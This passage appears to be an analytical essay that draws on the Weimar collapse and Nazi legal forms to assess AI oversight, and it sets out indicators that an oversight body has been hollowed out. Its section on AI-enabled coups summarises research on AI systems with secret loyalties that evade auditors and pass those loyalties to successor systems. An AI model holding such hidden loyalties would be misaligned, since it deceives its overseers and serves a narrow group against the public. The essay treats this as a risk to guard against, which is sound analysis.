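In March 1942 a court in Oldenburg sentenced Ewald Schlitt to five years in prison for abuse that had led to his wife's death. Hitler was furious at the leniency. Later that month, a supreme court panel led by Erwin Bumke changed the sentence to death. Bumke would have become Germany's acting president in 1934 if the cabinet had not merged the offices of president and chancellor.

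On 26 April 1942 Hitler complained to the Reichstag about judges and officials who, he said, hid behind their rights. Göring then read out a resolution that Lammers had drafted. It affirmed that Hitler could make any German fulfil his duties by whatever means he thought fit, "without being bound by existing legal provisions". The deputies approved it by standing up, and the Reichstag never met again.

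The resolution changed little, because Hitler had been ignoring the law when he wanted to since at least the killings of June 1934. But although he had just got his way in the Schlitt case through a telephone call and a compliant court, he still wanted about 800 deputies to confirm that he had been entitled to it.

### Why the regime kept the forms

Officials and judges were used to obeying orders that came in the proper form. Hartmannsgruber describes the chancellery as a legal camouflage for the dictatorship, and Hitler praised Lammers for knowing that his job was to find legal foundations for whatever the state needed. Proper legal form also made orders easier to carry out, since officials in a tax office or land registry can apply a statute without asking how or why it was made.

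Foreign opinion also mattered, as Hitler told his cabinet in 1937, and so did the appearance of continuity with the republic. The Bundestag's research service thinks the Act's original time limit served to make it look like the enabling acts of the early 1920s.

Sometimes the wording of a law hid its purpose. In 1937 Hitler asked for a law requiring an official permit to buy land in spa towns. The law would not mention Jews, but officials would refuse them permits.

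Hitler avoided formal rules that might restrict him. A commission began work on a new criminal code in autumn 1933, and the cabinet went through almost all of it in 1937. By early 1939 Gürtner reported that he had dealt with the party's objections. Hitler never issued the code, which Hartmannsgruber attributes to Hitler's dislike of binding himself.

### The testament of 1945

On 29 April 1945, the day before he killed himself, Hitler signed a political testament that separated the offices of president and chancellor, which he had merged in 1934. He named Admiral Karl Dönitz as Reich President and commander of the armed forces, and Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, as chancellor. He also expelled Göring, his designated successor until then, from the party.

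The secret law of December 1934 had let Hitler name his successor in both offices. It is doubtful that the law let him divide the offices between two people, but he did so, and nobody was left to object.

Hitler did not explain why he separated the offices of president and chancellor. One participant recalled him telling the cabinet in January 1937 that no successor could rule as he did, and that a later leader would have to answer to the Reichstag. That may be the reason, though by 1945 he may only have wanted to reward two men he still trusted.

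Goebbels killed himself on 1 May. Dönitz asked Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, who had been finance minister since Papen's government of 1932, to lead a cabinet. Germany again had a president and a separate head of government. They met their ministers daily in Flensburg, but governed almost nothing by the time British troops arrested them on 23 May.

### Telling a working body from a ceremonial one

A ceremonial body can still have members, a budget and a full calendar, so the table below lists more specific signs. The last column shows what someone outside the government could have learned at the time.

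| What to look at | What happened in Germany | Visible to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when the body meets | Hitler called off the Reichstag sitting planned for 30 January 1943 | Only that no sitting took place |
| Whether its committees work | Committees appointed in December 1933 never convened | Yes, from the absence of any reports |
| Who writes what it adopts | The head of the chancellery drafted the resolution of April 1942 | No |
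| What its members lose by refusing | Seats brought income and rank, and the party chose the candidates | Yes |
| Whether members decide together | Ministers approved drafts separately, in writing | Hardly, since the gazette still named the government |
| What happens after it rules against the powerful | The Gestapo seized the money that a court had awarded | Yes, to the parties and their lawyers |
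| Whether anyone needs its consent when its mandate runs out | Hitler extended the Enabling Act by decree in May 1943 | Yes, in the law gazette |

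## How far the German case applies to AI companies and regulators

Using the German case to judge AI oversight requires knowing why the checks on the chancellor failed, and historians disagree about that. Some blame the constitution, some blame a few conservative politicians, and others blame the Depression and the violent mass movement that grew during it. Each explanation implies that a monitor should watch something different.

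### The constitution

The political scientist Cindy Skach blames Weimar Germany's semi-presidential type of constitution, in which voters elect the head of state directly and the head of government answers to parliament. In *Borrowing Constitutional Designs*, Skach compares Weimar Germany with the French Fifth Republic, which has the same type of constitution. In a 2005 article, *Constitutional Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Skach warns new democracies against copying the model hastily.

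In Skach's account, the danger depends on who has a majority in parliament. If the president and the head of government share one, they have little reason to fight. If they come from opposing sides and only the head of government has a majority, they can usually divide the work. In what she calls divided minority government, neither the president, the head of government nor anyone else has a majority. Parliament can then reject laws but can't produce a stable government, and a president with emergency powers has a reason and a legal means to rule without parliament. Germany was in this position from March 1930.

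German chancellors often lacked a parliamentary majority in the 1920s under the same constitution, and the republic survived. In France, no party or alliance won a majority in the 2022 and 2024 parliamentary elections, and neither election led to rule by decree. The German constitution's design made the republic's collapse possible without making it likely in any particular year.

Other scholars conclude from Weimar that constitutions can do little. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argued in 2016 that even a well-designed constitution needs strong informal norms to protect it. In *Resisting democratic backsliding*, Choudhry (2018) answers them with secret reports that Franz Neumann, a critic of Fraenkel's theory of the dual state, wrote with two other German exiles for American intelligence in the 1940s. Choudhry finds in the reports a theory that constitutions last when the main parties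 match the country's main social and economic divisions and each party has more to gain by competing under the rules than by overthrowing them. A constitution can encourage this by how it treats parties.

If these explanations are right, a monitor can start before any crisis by reading the rules. The monitor should look for rules that could punish people for using a check, such as the president's power to dissolve the Reichstag, which meant deputies could lose their seats for using one. The monitor should also ask whether the people who hold a check would be better off without it.

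### The choices of a few conservatives

In *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996), the historian Henry Turner argued that a few men's decisions led to Hitler's appointment, and that a military government had been a realistic alternative. Timothy Ryback's *Takeover* supports him. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Ryback relied mainly on newspapers, diaries and letters from the time, and found that Hitler's plans kept failing until the last days of January 1933. After the November election, his party was deep in debt and its members were fighting one another.

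The Nazis' weakness helped them. On 4 January 1933 a banker who feared a revival of the left brought Hitler and Papen together at his villa in Cologne. He then raised the limit on the party's borrowing. Peter Fritzsche, another historian in the essay, argues that German conservatives wanted authoritarian rule so badly that they couldn't risk letting Hitler ruin his party, their only source of mass support. Benjamin Carter Hett goes further in *The Death of Democracy*, arguing that the right created the deadlock in the first place because it wanted to shut more than half the population out of politics.

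*How Hitler Used Democracy to Take Power* (Ryback, 2024) gives Hitler a larger role, saying that he used his 37 per cent of the vote to block parliament and forced Hindenburg to rule by decree. The dates don't fit, because Hindenburg was already overriding parliament by decree in July 1930, two months before the Nazis' first big success. Nazi votes later made it much harder to return to parliamentary government, but Hett's account of how the deadlock began is more convincing.

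On this view, a monitor should identify the few people whose consent would be enough to end a check, and find out whether they still want the check. Hugenberg was openly hostile to parliament, but Papen made Hitler his offer privately in Cologne. Such secrecy limits how much a monitor who follows individuals can learn in time.

### Depression, violence and a mass movement

Papen's meeting with Hitler in January 1933 mattered largely because Hitler led the largest party in the country. In July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists together won just over half the vote, so most voters had chosen a party that wanted a dictatorship. Brüning had cut public jobs, wages and unemployment insurance during the Depression. Hett thinks he did so to show the Allies that Germany could not pay reparations, though many historians put less weight on his decisions.

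Violence also mattered. On 22 February 1933 about 50,000 men from the SA, the SS and the Stahlhelm, a nationalist veterans' league, became auxiliary police in Prussia. Fritzsche argues that the violence silenced opponents and also made accomplices of the spectators who enjoyed seeing the Nazis humiliate people in public. By the summer, most of the 48 per cent who had voted against the government parties in March were no longer visible as opponents.

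A monitor who accepts this explanation would track outside pressures such as unemployment and fear, and whether the public would punish anyone who weakened a check. For AI, the equivalent pressures are a race between companies or countries, or a war that makes safety reviews seem dispensable.

The three explanations mostly answer different questions. Mass support explains why Hitler was a candidate for chancellor, and the constitution explains why one man could appoint him. Only the choices of Hindenburg, Papen and their circle explain why he was appointed when the Nazis were losing votes. Aziz Huq, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Chicago, takes a similar view of the United States. He told Selcuk Gultasli, in *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, that slow structural forces and unpredictable events both matter, and that the weight given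 to each is partly a philosophical choice.

### Objections to the comparison

Weimar Germany is an extreme case, studied because of how it ended. A single case chosen for its outcome can't show how often the same warning signs appear without a dictatorship following. This happened in Germany in 1923, when some of the signs appeared but the government later gave up its emergency powers. Counting decrees or noting a parliament's long adjournment would therefore produce false alarms, and the German record can't be used to estimate how many.

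Hindsight makes the German warning signs easier to pick out, because anyone who compiles them today already knows which ones mattered. Fritzsche writes that many Germans felt relieved at the end of 1932 because the worst seemed to be over. A careful monitor might have agreed, since the Nazis had lost votes in the November election.

The Nazis also relied on terror as much as on law. *How Hitler Created A Dictatorship in 53 Days*, in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, reports that Ryback's later book *53 Days* stresses that they obtained power by constitutional means. Those means don't explain why 26 Social Democrats were missing when the Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act. If the Nazis gained power mainly through arrests, a theory about legal forms focuses on the wrong cause.

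The objection about companies is the most serious. An AI company has no police, so it can't arrest its directors or ban its competitors. It has to obey courts. Its staff can resign, its customers can buy from someone else, and its investors can sell, whereas Germans in 1934 could at most emigrate.

This is correct, but leaving a company is a weak form of control. It works only while there is somewhere better to go. It also removes the people most likely to object, which may make the remaining staff and directors easier to manage. The objection mostly does not apply to governments that use AI, because they do have police and armies.

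### Hungary and the legal route

Leaders can remove the limits on their power without terror, as several modern cases show. Kim Lane Scheppele, a sociologist at Princeton, uses the term "autocratic legalism" for cases where a leader does this through an electoral mandate and lawful procedures. Her main example in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) is Hungary under Viktor Orbán. In 2010 his party won 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats, which was enough to amend the constitution because that required only a single two-thirds vote of parliament.

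Orbán's government kept Hungary's institutions and changed who ran them:

- The constitutional court got extra judges, chosen by his party, together with new powers to hear complaints from citizens. It took him three years to control it.
- A lower retirement age for judges opened up nearly half the posts of court president in the lower courts.
- New appointees to public bodies got longer terms, so that they would outlast the government that had chosen them.
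- New parliamentary rules stopped opposition members from amending government bills or even speaking on the floor.

The Nazis had also changed parliament's rules before an important vote, but Orbán did it without a state of emergency or mass arrests. His opponents were more likely to lose a job than to go to prison.

Observers found each measure hard to judge on its own. The extra judges, for example, could have been meant to pack the court or to help it with a heavier workload. Poland's government defended its judicial changes by saying that it had borrowed them all from other EU members. Scheppele argues that democracies legitimately differ in their rules, but that some combinations of legitimate rules are toxic. Democracy Paradox (2026) lists another of her articles with the subtitle "Why Government Checklists Do Not Work", and anyone drawing up a checklist for AI oversight should take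 that warning seriously.

She also warns about the German comparison. People learn a simplified "Hitler scenario" with a fire, an emergency, paramilitaries and a war, and feel safe as long as none of these appears. New autocrats know this and avoid them. She adds that this leaves room to repeat history through its "less well-known subplots". Those subplots are the useful part of the German record: the rule that counted absent deputies as present, the commissioners who voted for the states, and the cabinet that approved laws without meeting.

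Her cases help answer the objection that Germany is an extreme case, because they ended differently. By 2018 she thought Russia and Venezuela had stopped being democracies, while Ecuador seemed to have pulled back when its president accepted that he couldn't extend his term. In Poland, protests led the president to veto two of three bills on the courts. *Autocratic Legalism 2.0*, by Fabio de Sa e Silva, describes country studies that tested the theory's assumptions on Brazil, India and South Africa. By mid-2026 Huq was naming Hungary and Poland as countries where people were working out what comes after populism. Hungary's checks had been badly weakened, but the outcome was apparently less final than Germany's.

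Huq also thinks American democracy is eroding "under the cover of law". One obstacle to this erosion is that state and local governments run the elections, so the president would have to capture many separate bodies. Prussia's police were a similar obstacle to Hitler's allies until Papen took them over in 1932.

These methods require control over the rules for appointing people, setting their terms and running their meetings, but not an army. Whoever controls a company usually has this control over its internal bodies, and a government has it over its agencies. The comparison is therefore strongest for changes to an oversight body's membership and procedures, and weakest for anything that depended on the SA.

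### Why Hitler needed other people

Throughout this period, the people who carried out orders could also refuse them. Doubts about the army ended Papen's plan to rule by force in 1932, and Hindenburg's threat of martial law in 1934 depended on the generals. Hitler kept up legal formalities partly to secure the obedience of officials and judges.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this dependence if it surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They describe three risk factors.

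The first is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A ruler today has to persuade, pay or frighten many people, whereas AI workers could simply follow his instructions. The authors don't expect this to happen by default, because there will be pressure to make AI systems obey the law. But leaders can use the authority they already have to push for systems that obey them. In one of the authors' scenarios, an army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first. An instruction to obey a particular leader would work like the German soldiers' oath to Hitler, except that the machines might have no conscience to make them hesitate.

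Secret loyalty, the next factor, has no good parallel in the German case, where most people's loyalties were fairly open. An AI system could appear to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. If one generation of systems helped to build the next, it could pass the loyalty on. Auditors might miss it because they had weaker tools or too little access. The 2025 paper judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, but expected this to become easier once AI did most of the development work.

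The last factor is exclusive access. Rising costs, faster progress and government control could leave very few organisations at the frontier, and their leaders could keep the strongest systems for themselves. They would then have better strategic advice and hacking tools than the courts, parliaments and journalists who were supposed to check them. Exclusive access would also worsen the other two factors by helping a leader install loyal systems and hide secret loyalties.

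The paper mostly covers coups that use AI, but it also discusses the slow, legal route to power. Governments have many powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let them enforce every minor rule against their opponents. A government could also replace the staff of a body that is supposed to restrain it, such as an electoral commission, with AI systems loyal to the head of state. This would hollow out the commission, which would keep its statute, building and name but have nobody inside able to object.

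### Power could also concentrate without a coup

Hadshar described a quieter version to Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025. In this scenario, Americans still vote, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Few people have jobs. Candidates compete over the size of state payments, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A small group decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people believe.

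She thinks deliberate grabs for power, the loss of people's economic leverage, and growing difficulty in understanding what is happening would reinforce one another. If nobody needs your labour, going on strike puts no pressure on anyone, and if you also rely on AI systems to make sense of events, you may not notice when you have reason to strike.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that nobody would have to plan any of this. Economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, even if every AI system does what its owner wants. Influence in one area then helps to win influence in another, for example when rich companies lobby for favourable laws. Forethought researchers make the related point that a state that lives on revenue from AI companies might neglect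 its citizens, as countries that live on oil revenue often do.

This argument is hard to turn into a monitoring method because the process would have no single culprit and would not happen on a particular date. Germany's Social Democrats had a similar difficulty in 1930, when they knew they could go too far in tolerating Brüning but never named the event that would show they had done so. A monitor could still track how much a government or company depends on people, using measures such as the share of tax revenue that comes from wages or the number of people who would have to agree before a policy took effect.

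### Inside an AI company

Much of this could start inside the companies. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and their co-authors at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, examine internal deployment, when a company uses an AI system that nobody outside can use. They argue that a company or a small group within it could gain a great deal of power this way without outsiders noticing or being able to stop it.

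Outsiders might not notice the improvements, which could come from software alone. People who follow the industry watch for new data centres and large chip purchases, and better algorithms don't require either. Outsiders might also be unable to respond, because regulators work at human speed and a strike would do little harm to a company that hardly needs staff.

The paper illustrates the speed with a calculation. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and AI raises this to nine times, a normal year's progress takes *t* years, where 9<sup>*t*</sup> = 3, or half a year. The paper describes this as tripling the rate of progress, but a year's progress in six months is a doubling. The input is also an assumption, as the paper acknowledges. Even so, the example shows a practical problem for an oversight body that reviews a company once a year. Each review would have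 to cover twice as much change, and the body might have only the same reports and staff as before.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point out that all these arguments depend on AI that can do nearly everything people do. Forethought said in April 2025 that AI was still too limited to help much with a coup, and Hadshar says she would worry only about moderate concentration of power if progress stopped. AI has improved quickly since then, particularly in software engineering and hacking, so its limits are less reassuring than they were. But soldiers and police officers do physical work, and replacing them would take large numbers of capable robots, which an army would have to buy, test and deploy in view of many people.

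Opponents would have AI too, and a small group would gain much less if courts, newspapers, rival companies and opposition parties all had systems of similar quality. Forethought's paper acknowledges this and therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that companies share capabilities more widely.

Almost everyone would lose if a handful of people took control, including most rich and powerful people. Hadshar takes seriously the objection that they should therefore unite to prevent it, but she doubts that people will become sensible when they haven't been before. The German evidence supports her doubt. The Centre's deputies, the conservative ministers and the generals each had something to lose from Hitler's rule, yet each made a separate arrangement with him.

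Human refusal mattered most while other checks still had some force. In 1932, doubts about what the army could do stopped Papen. After 1934, Judge Kreyssig lost his post for protesting against the killing of disabled patients, and his protest did not end the killings. The argument that replacing officials with machines would change little, because most of them obeyed Hitler anyway, is partly right about those later years.

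AI might even improve on human officials, since a system trained to follow the law and refuse every unlawful order would have served the Weimar Republic better than its civil service did. Whether anyone gets such a system depends on who writes its instructions, who can change them, and what it does when two authorities disagree about the law, as Prussia and the national government did in 1932.

Evidence about how AI is affecting power now is thin. Huq warns that few studies connect changes in media to changes in political behaviour, and that their results are often inconclusive. He is more confident about government use of AI, which powerful, centralised organisations adopted first, especially in policing and national security. He finds it hard to name large-scale projects that help weaker parties in court. He also notes that governments have come to depend on a few companies for computing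 and prediction. These are ordinary concentrations of power, well short of anything Forethought describes.

Hadshar concedes that government oversight of AI companies could make a coup by a company less likely but an abuse of power by the government more likely. German history is a reason to take this risk seriously, because the president's emergency powers were meant to protect the republic but helped Hitler destroy it.

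### What carries over

| Feature of the German case | Does it apply to AI oversight? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A body keeps its legal form and loses its power | Yes | It takes only control over members, terms and procedures |
| Using a check can cost its holders their positions | Yes | Many overseers depend on the people they oversee for their posts, money or information |
| Each holder makes a separate arrangement | Yes | Directors, staff and regulators may also hesitate to object alone |
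| Police and paramilitaries intimidate the holders | Not to companies, possibly to governments | Companies have no lawful means of arrest |
| Nobody can leave | No, while there is competition | Staff and customers can go elsewhere, though their departure may weaken internal opposition |
| The leader needs many people to cooperate | Uncertain | It depends on how much work AI takes over and whom it obeys |
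| Legal forms leave a public record | Uncertain | A leader who needs fewer officials has less reason to keep up appearances |
| The signs predict a collapse | Uncertain | One case chosen for its ending can't give a rate |

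## Signs that an oversight body no longer constrains anyone

A sign of failure is an observable fact that is more likely if a check has stopped working than if it still works. Many reassuring facts don't help distinguish the two cases. The Reichstag still had members, salaries and its own president in 1942, when it no longer constrained Hitler. An unpaid court judgment against the government is better evidence of failure, because governments usually pay when courts still bind them.

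The procedure below has six steps, and an outsider can carry out most of them with public documents.

### List the checks and their holders

The assessment starts with powers rather than organisations. It lists every check on each decision worth controlling, using the same columns as the table of the chancellor's checks in 1919. A body that holds no check is only an adviser, like the committee that Hitler promised the Centre Party, which was only advisory from its first day.

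Each check also needs a baseline, made up of a date when it demonstrably worked and the staff, money, files and votes its holder had then. The list should also show how many checks each holder has. In 1919, for example, the Reichstag held five of the nine.

### Read the rules now in force

Commentators often quote a body's founding charter, but the monitor needs the current text and the date of every amendment.

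Studies of central banks and regulators show which legal clauses to check. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scores 16 features of central bank law from 0 to 1. A governor's term scores 1 if it is longer than eight years and 0 if the governor serves at the appointer's discretion. The rules on dismissal score 0 if the government can dismiss the governor without conditions. For regulators, *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) adds questions about who pays for the agency, who controls its staff, who can overturn its decisions and whether its head can serve again, since a head who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

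The monitor should also find out who can change the oversight body's rules. If the people it supervises can change its membership, quorum or mandate on their own, every other protection lasts only as long as they want it to. Governments do use this power. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni, 2022) studies European politicians who created independent regulators, came into conflict with them and in some cases took back or changed the powers they had granted.

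A rule change that helps only one side deserves more attention just before a contested decision than in a quiet year. The Reichstag changed its rules on absent members hours before it voted on the Enabling Act, when the government feared a boycott.

### How well written rules predict behaviour

Most of the evidence on this question comes from central banks, regulators and courts.

Cukierman and colleagues compared central banks in 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They scored each bank's legal independence, counted how often it changed its governor, and surveyed monetary specialists about actual practice. The legal scores had almost no correlation with how often governors changed. Rich and poor countries had nearly the same median legal score, but more than half of the developing countries changed governors more often than any industrial country did. Argentine law gave the governor a four-year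 term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and the average stay was about one year.

They then tested which measure was associated with inflation. To keep a few extreme cases from dominating, they used *D* = *π* / (1 + *π*), where *π* is the inflation rate, so that 100 per cent inflation gives a *D* of 0.5. In the developing countries, the legal score did not help explain inflation, but one more change of governor per year was associated with a *D* that was higher by 0.28. A country that replaces its governor every two years instead of every five makes 0.3 more changes a year, which corresponds to a *D* that is higher by 0.084. If its inflation would otherwise be 10 per cent, or a *D* of 0.09, that difference corresponds to inflation of about 21 per cent.

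Among industrial countries, those whose central banks scored higher on legal independence did have lower inflation. The effect came entirely from clauses limiting how much the bank could lend to the government, and clauses about appointing and dismissing governors added nothing. This suggests that a specific prohibition, which anyone can see being broken, works better than a general guarantee of independence.

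In a smaller group of 22 countries, the specialists' answers about practice also predicted inflation, and the legal score again did not. But the specialists knew their country's inflation rate when they answered, which may have influenced their judgment.

Later studies cast doubt on the turnover measure. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) found that turnover was often no longer significant once the analysis included other causes of inflation, and became significant again only when the sample included high-inflation countries. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007) used data on governors in 137 countries and concluded that turnover is a poor indicator of independence, partly because high inflation itself leads to governors losing their posts. Cukierman and colleagues had already found that turnover and inflation each affect the other. Frequent changes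 of leadership are therefore a reason to investigate an oversight body, but they do not prove that anyone has captured it.

A regulator's independence on paper can differ widely from its independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti plot 16 European regulators by their written independence and their actual independence from politicians. The written score accounts for 5 per cent of the variation in actual independence. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's was less so. Drawing on Maggetti's *De facto independence after delegation* (2007), they conclude that written independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

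Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, reach a more hopeful result with a larger sample of 87 agencies and 321 chief executives in 17 Western European countries. They measured actual independence by how long chiefs stayed and how often a new chief arrived within six months of a new government. The raw correlation between written and actual independence was 0.03. Once they allowed for the strength of the rule of law and the number of parties whose consent a government needs, agencies with stronger statutes were more independent in practice. The effect was modest, about half that of the rule of law, and it weakened when they used a window of nine or twelve months.

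Courts' independence on paper also fails to predict their independence in practice. *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On* (Voigt, Gutmann and Feld 2014) scored the independence of each country's highest court, once from legal texts and once from events between 1970 and 2010. Across 114 countries, the two scores had a correlation of −0.01. Only the score based on events was associated with economic growth, confirming what *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (Feld and Voigt 2003) had found in 57 countries. A country moving from a wholly dependent court to a wholly independent one would grow 1.3 percentage points faster each year, though no country makes so large a change. The benefit also depended on the number of other checks in the political system. That fits the German case, where the State Court's ruling of October 1932 needed a president willing to enforce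 it.

Constitutional rights are similar, because a government can easily promise rights it intends to violate. Of the countries whose constitutions ban torture, 12.3 per cent fully uphold the ban, according to research publicised by the University of Virginia. Chilton and Versteeg (2025) compared countries between 1946 and 2018 and found that rights were less well protected in practice under new constitutions with many rights than under those with fewer.

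In these studies, records of practice usually predicted behaviour better than legal texts did. Legal texts predicted it best where governments generally obeyed the law and where a clause set a definite limit. But inflation and growth are only indirect measures of whether a body can refuse anything, so the findings are more useful for deciding where to look than for deciding how much weight to give each sign.

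### Collect the record of use

The record covers what the body has done, and with what resources, since the baseline date.

| What to collect | Why it is informative | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies and acting heads | An acting head usually has no fixed term, and empty seats can cost a body its quorum | Slow appointments, or candidates who decline |
| Turnover | Each replacement is another chance to choose someone compliant | Retirement, or better pay elsewhere |
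| Budget and staff for each case handled | Overseers can't check what they have no time to read | Cuts that affect every public body equally |
| Meetings held, and who called them | A holder who can't call a meeting may be unable to refuse in time | Less business to deal with |
| Reports published on time | Without them outsiders lose sight of the other signs | A new format, or a real need for secrecy |
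| Refusals issued and obeyed | They show the power in use | Applicants who have learned to propose only what will pass |

The numbers in this table mean little by themselves. Ten refusals in a year are many if the body reviewed twelve proposals and few if it reviewed two thousand.

The dates of turnover matter as well as the rate. Cukierman and colleagues put the danger level at roughly one change of central bank governor every four or five years, since a governor who serves a shorter time than the government is easier to influence. Hanretty and Koop looked at changes within six months of a change of government, which can reveal political replacements that the overall rate misses. After the Greek election of March 2004, for example, the new government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator, the only such change at that agency in five changes of government.

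Governments rarely dismiss the heads of oversight bodies, because most leave before that happens. Much more often, a government declines to reappoint someone, which a monitor who counts only dismissals will miss. When the British government did not reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading in 2000, some observers said he was not up to the job, while others said he had lost it for refusing politically inspired demands for inquiries. The record looks the same in both cases, so the monitor also has to find out which demands the person had most recently refused.

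### Look for new routes around the body

A body can keep all its powers while the decisions it used to review are made elsewhere. The best measure of this is the share of those decisions that bypass it, counting all decisions of the same kind whatever they are called. After March 1933, Hitler's cabinet called its measures laws, so someone counting only emergency decrees would have seen fewer of them and might have thought that parliament was recovering.

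New reporting lines are another sign to watch for. AEI's *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies* discusses an order that put independent US agencies under White House review and told agency heads to align their priorities with the administration's. It argues that this may improve decisions, because independent agencies have often been weak at economic analysis. Even if that is right, the order changes who sees a rule before it takes effect. A monitor should find out whether the reviewers can stop a rule or only comment on it, and whether they publish their requests.

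Informal channels, such as Lammers's conversations with Hitler, leave less evidence than formal ones. Outsiders can look for signs such as an overseer's staff sending drafts to the people they supervise, or a decision that came out before the meeting scheduled to make it.

### Look for mergers of offices

The first sentence of the law of August 1934 merged the offices of president and chancellor, but offices can merge in practice earlier and without any announcement. In March 1933 Hermann Göring was both president of the Reichstag and in charge of the Prussian police, who were holding some of its deputies. No law had joined those two posts, though it was public knowledge that he held both.

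The signs are therefore mostly about people. The monitor can check whether one person signs in two roles, whether an overseer holds a second post with the organisation it supervises, and where members worked before and expect to work next. Cukierman and colleagues give a central bank no points on this measure if the law lets its governor hold another government office. Gilardi and Maggetti count people's moves between a regulator and politics, and between a regulator and the companies it regulates, because either politicians or companies can capture it. They expect an agency with little independence from one group to have a good deal of independence from the other.

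### Find the last refusal and what happened next

A monitor can learn more from tracing what followed a single refusal than from reading several years of the body's minutes. The monitor should establish whether the refusal stopped the decision, whether the decision came back in another form, what happened to the person who refused, and whether the body ever refused again.

| Refusal | What happened next |
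|---|---|
| July 1930: the Reichstag annuls Brüning's decrees | The president dissolves it, and the programme returns by decree within ten days |
| September 1932: the Reichstag votes Papen out | Papen stays as chancellor |
| October 1932: the State Court rejects the dismissal of Prussia's ministers | They regain the title but not the ministries or the police |
| January 1933: Hindenburg refuses Schleicher a dissolution | Schleicher resigns |
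| June 1934: Hindenburg threatens to dismiss Hitler | Hitler ends the crisis by killing his rivals, and takes over the president's powers in August |
| July 1936: the Supreme Labour Court rules against the Gestapo | The Gestapo seizes the money |

Only Schleicher's case is a clear success for the holder. Hindenburg also got what he asked for in June 1934, but the killings left him weaker, and a monitor would have had to keep watching to notice this.

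### The chancellor's score

In Germany, the share of rules made without a vote of parliament was about 5 per cent in 1930, using the usual textbook count of five emergency decrees. By Schneider's figures, it rose to 55 per cent (42 of 76) in 1931 and 92 per cent (60 of 65) in 1932. Using the higher textbook counts of decrees changes the 1931 and 1932 shares by only a percentage point. After the Enabling Act, the government made 99 per cent of all laws.

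The share was still negligible in 1930, when the Reichstag's annulment power failed, and did not pass one half until 1931. Someone who followed the refusal of July 1930 through to its outcome would have seen the problem about a year earlier. After 1933 the share stayed close to its maximum, so it could not show that the cabinet was still losing its own function. The number of cabinet meetings is the better measure of that decline.

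The scores below combine the steps. They are judgments, and another reader could reasonably move some of them by a grade.

| Check | End of 1930 | End of 1932 | End of August 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal by the president | Working | Working | Merged with the office it checked |
| Confidence | Weakened: deputies fear an election | Hollow: a chancellor lost and stayed | Hollow |
| Revocation of decrees | Weakened: using it led to dissolution | Hollow: the September vote had no effect | Hollow |
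| Laws and budget | Weakened: budget measures came by decree | Hollow: 92 per cent by decree | Hollow |
| State Court | No case to judge by | Weakened: the president did not enforce all of a ruling | Hollow: no plaintiff able to sue |
| Reichsrat's objection | Working, but weak by design | Working, but weak by design | Abolished |
| Elections | Working | Working | Hollow: one legal party |

At the end of 1932, Hindenburg, who was 85, held the only working check that could remove a chancellor. The procedure would have shown that his judgment had replaced that of several institutions, though it would not have predicted that he would appoint Hitler.

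Standard ratings of democracy are much coarser. The Polity dataset, which political scientists use to compare regimes, gives each country one overall score per year. It still rates Germany as a democracy in 1932 and as an autocracy in 1933, so it does not show the decline before Hitler took office. This is partly because it was ambiguous who the executive was. In 1932 the chancellor alone was tightly constrained, but the president and chancellor acting together were not. A single rating of the executive can reflect only one of these descriptions. A monitor avoids this problem by scoring each check separately.

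*Early-Warning Signals of Democratic Collapse* (Tozzi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of Germany from 1928 to 1934. It combines six factors, including unemployment, Nazi Party membership and the yearly number of Article 48 decrees, into an index of stress, and reports a threshold beyond which the checks collapse. The result is not evidence of a threshold, because Tozzi chose both the weights of the factors and the yearly scores for the collapse that the model was meant to explain, then fitted a curve with four adjustable parameters to seven data points. The S-shape of the curve was chosen in advance, so it would show a tipping point in almost any series that rose quickly in the middle. The yearly count of decrees also stops being a useful measure after the Enabling Act.

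### How the signs fail

Some oversight bodies have no refusals on record because they never needed to refuse, just as a Reichstag doesn't need to vote out a chancellor who resigns first. A monitor can look for other evidence that such a body still constrains people, such as plans that changed after an informal conversation, withdrawn applications, or requests for advice before a decision. This evidence is often private, as was Brüning's admission to his cabinet that he needed Social Democratic votes.

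Low turnover can mean that nobody dares to remove overseers, or that they are so obedient that nobody has any reason to. Erwin Bumke had been president of Germany's supreme court for 13 years when he delivered the death sentence Hitler wanted in the Schlitt case. Voigt and colleagues count a long term of office towards a court's independence, but they acknowledge that a dictator could appoint family and friends as judges and never need to dismiss them or cut their pay.

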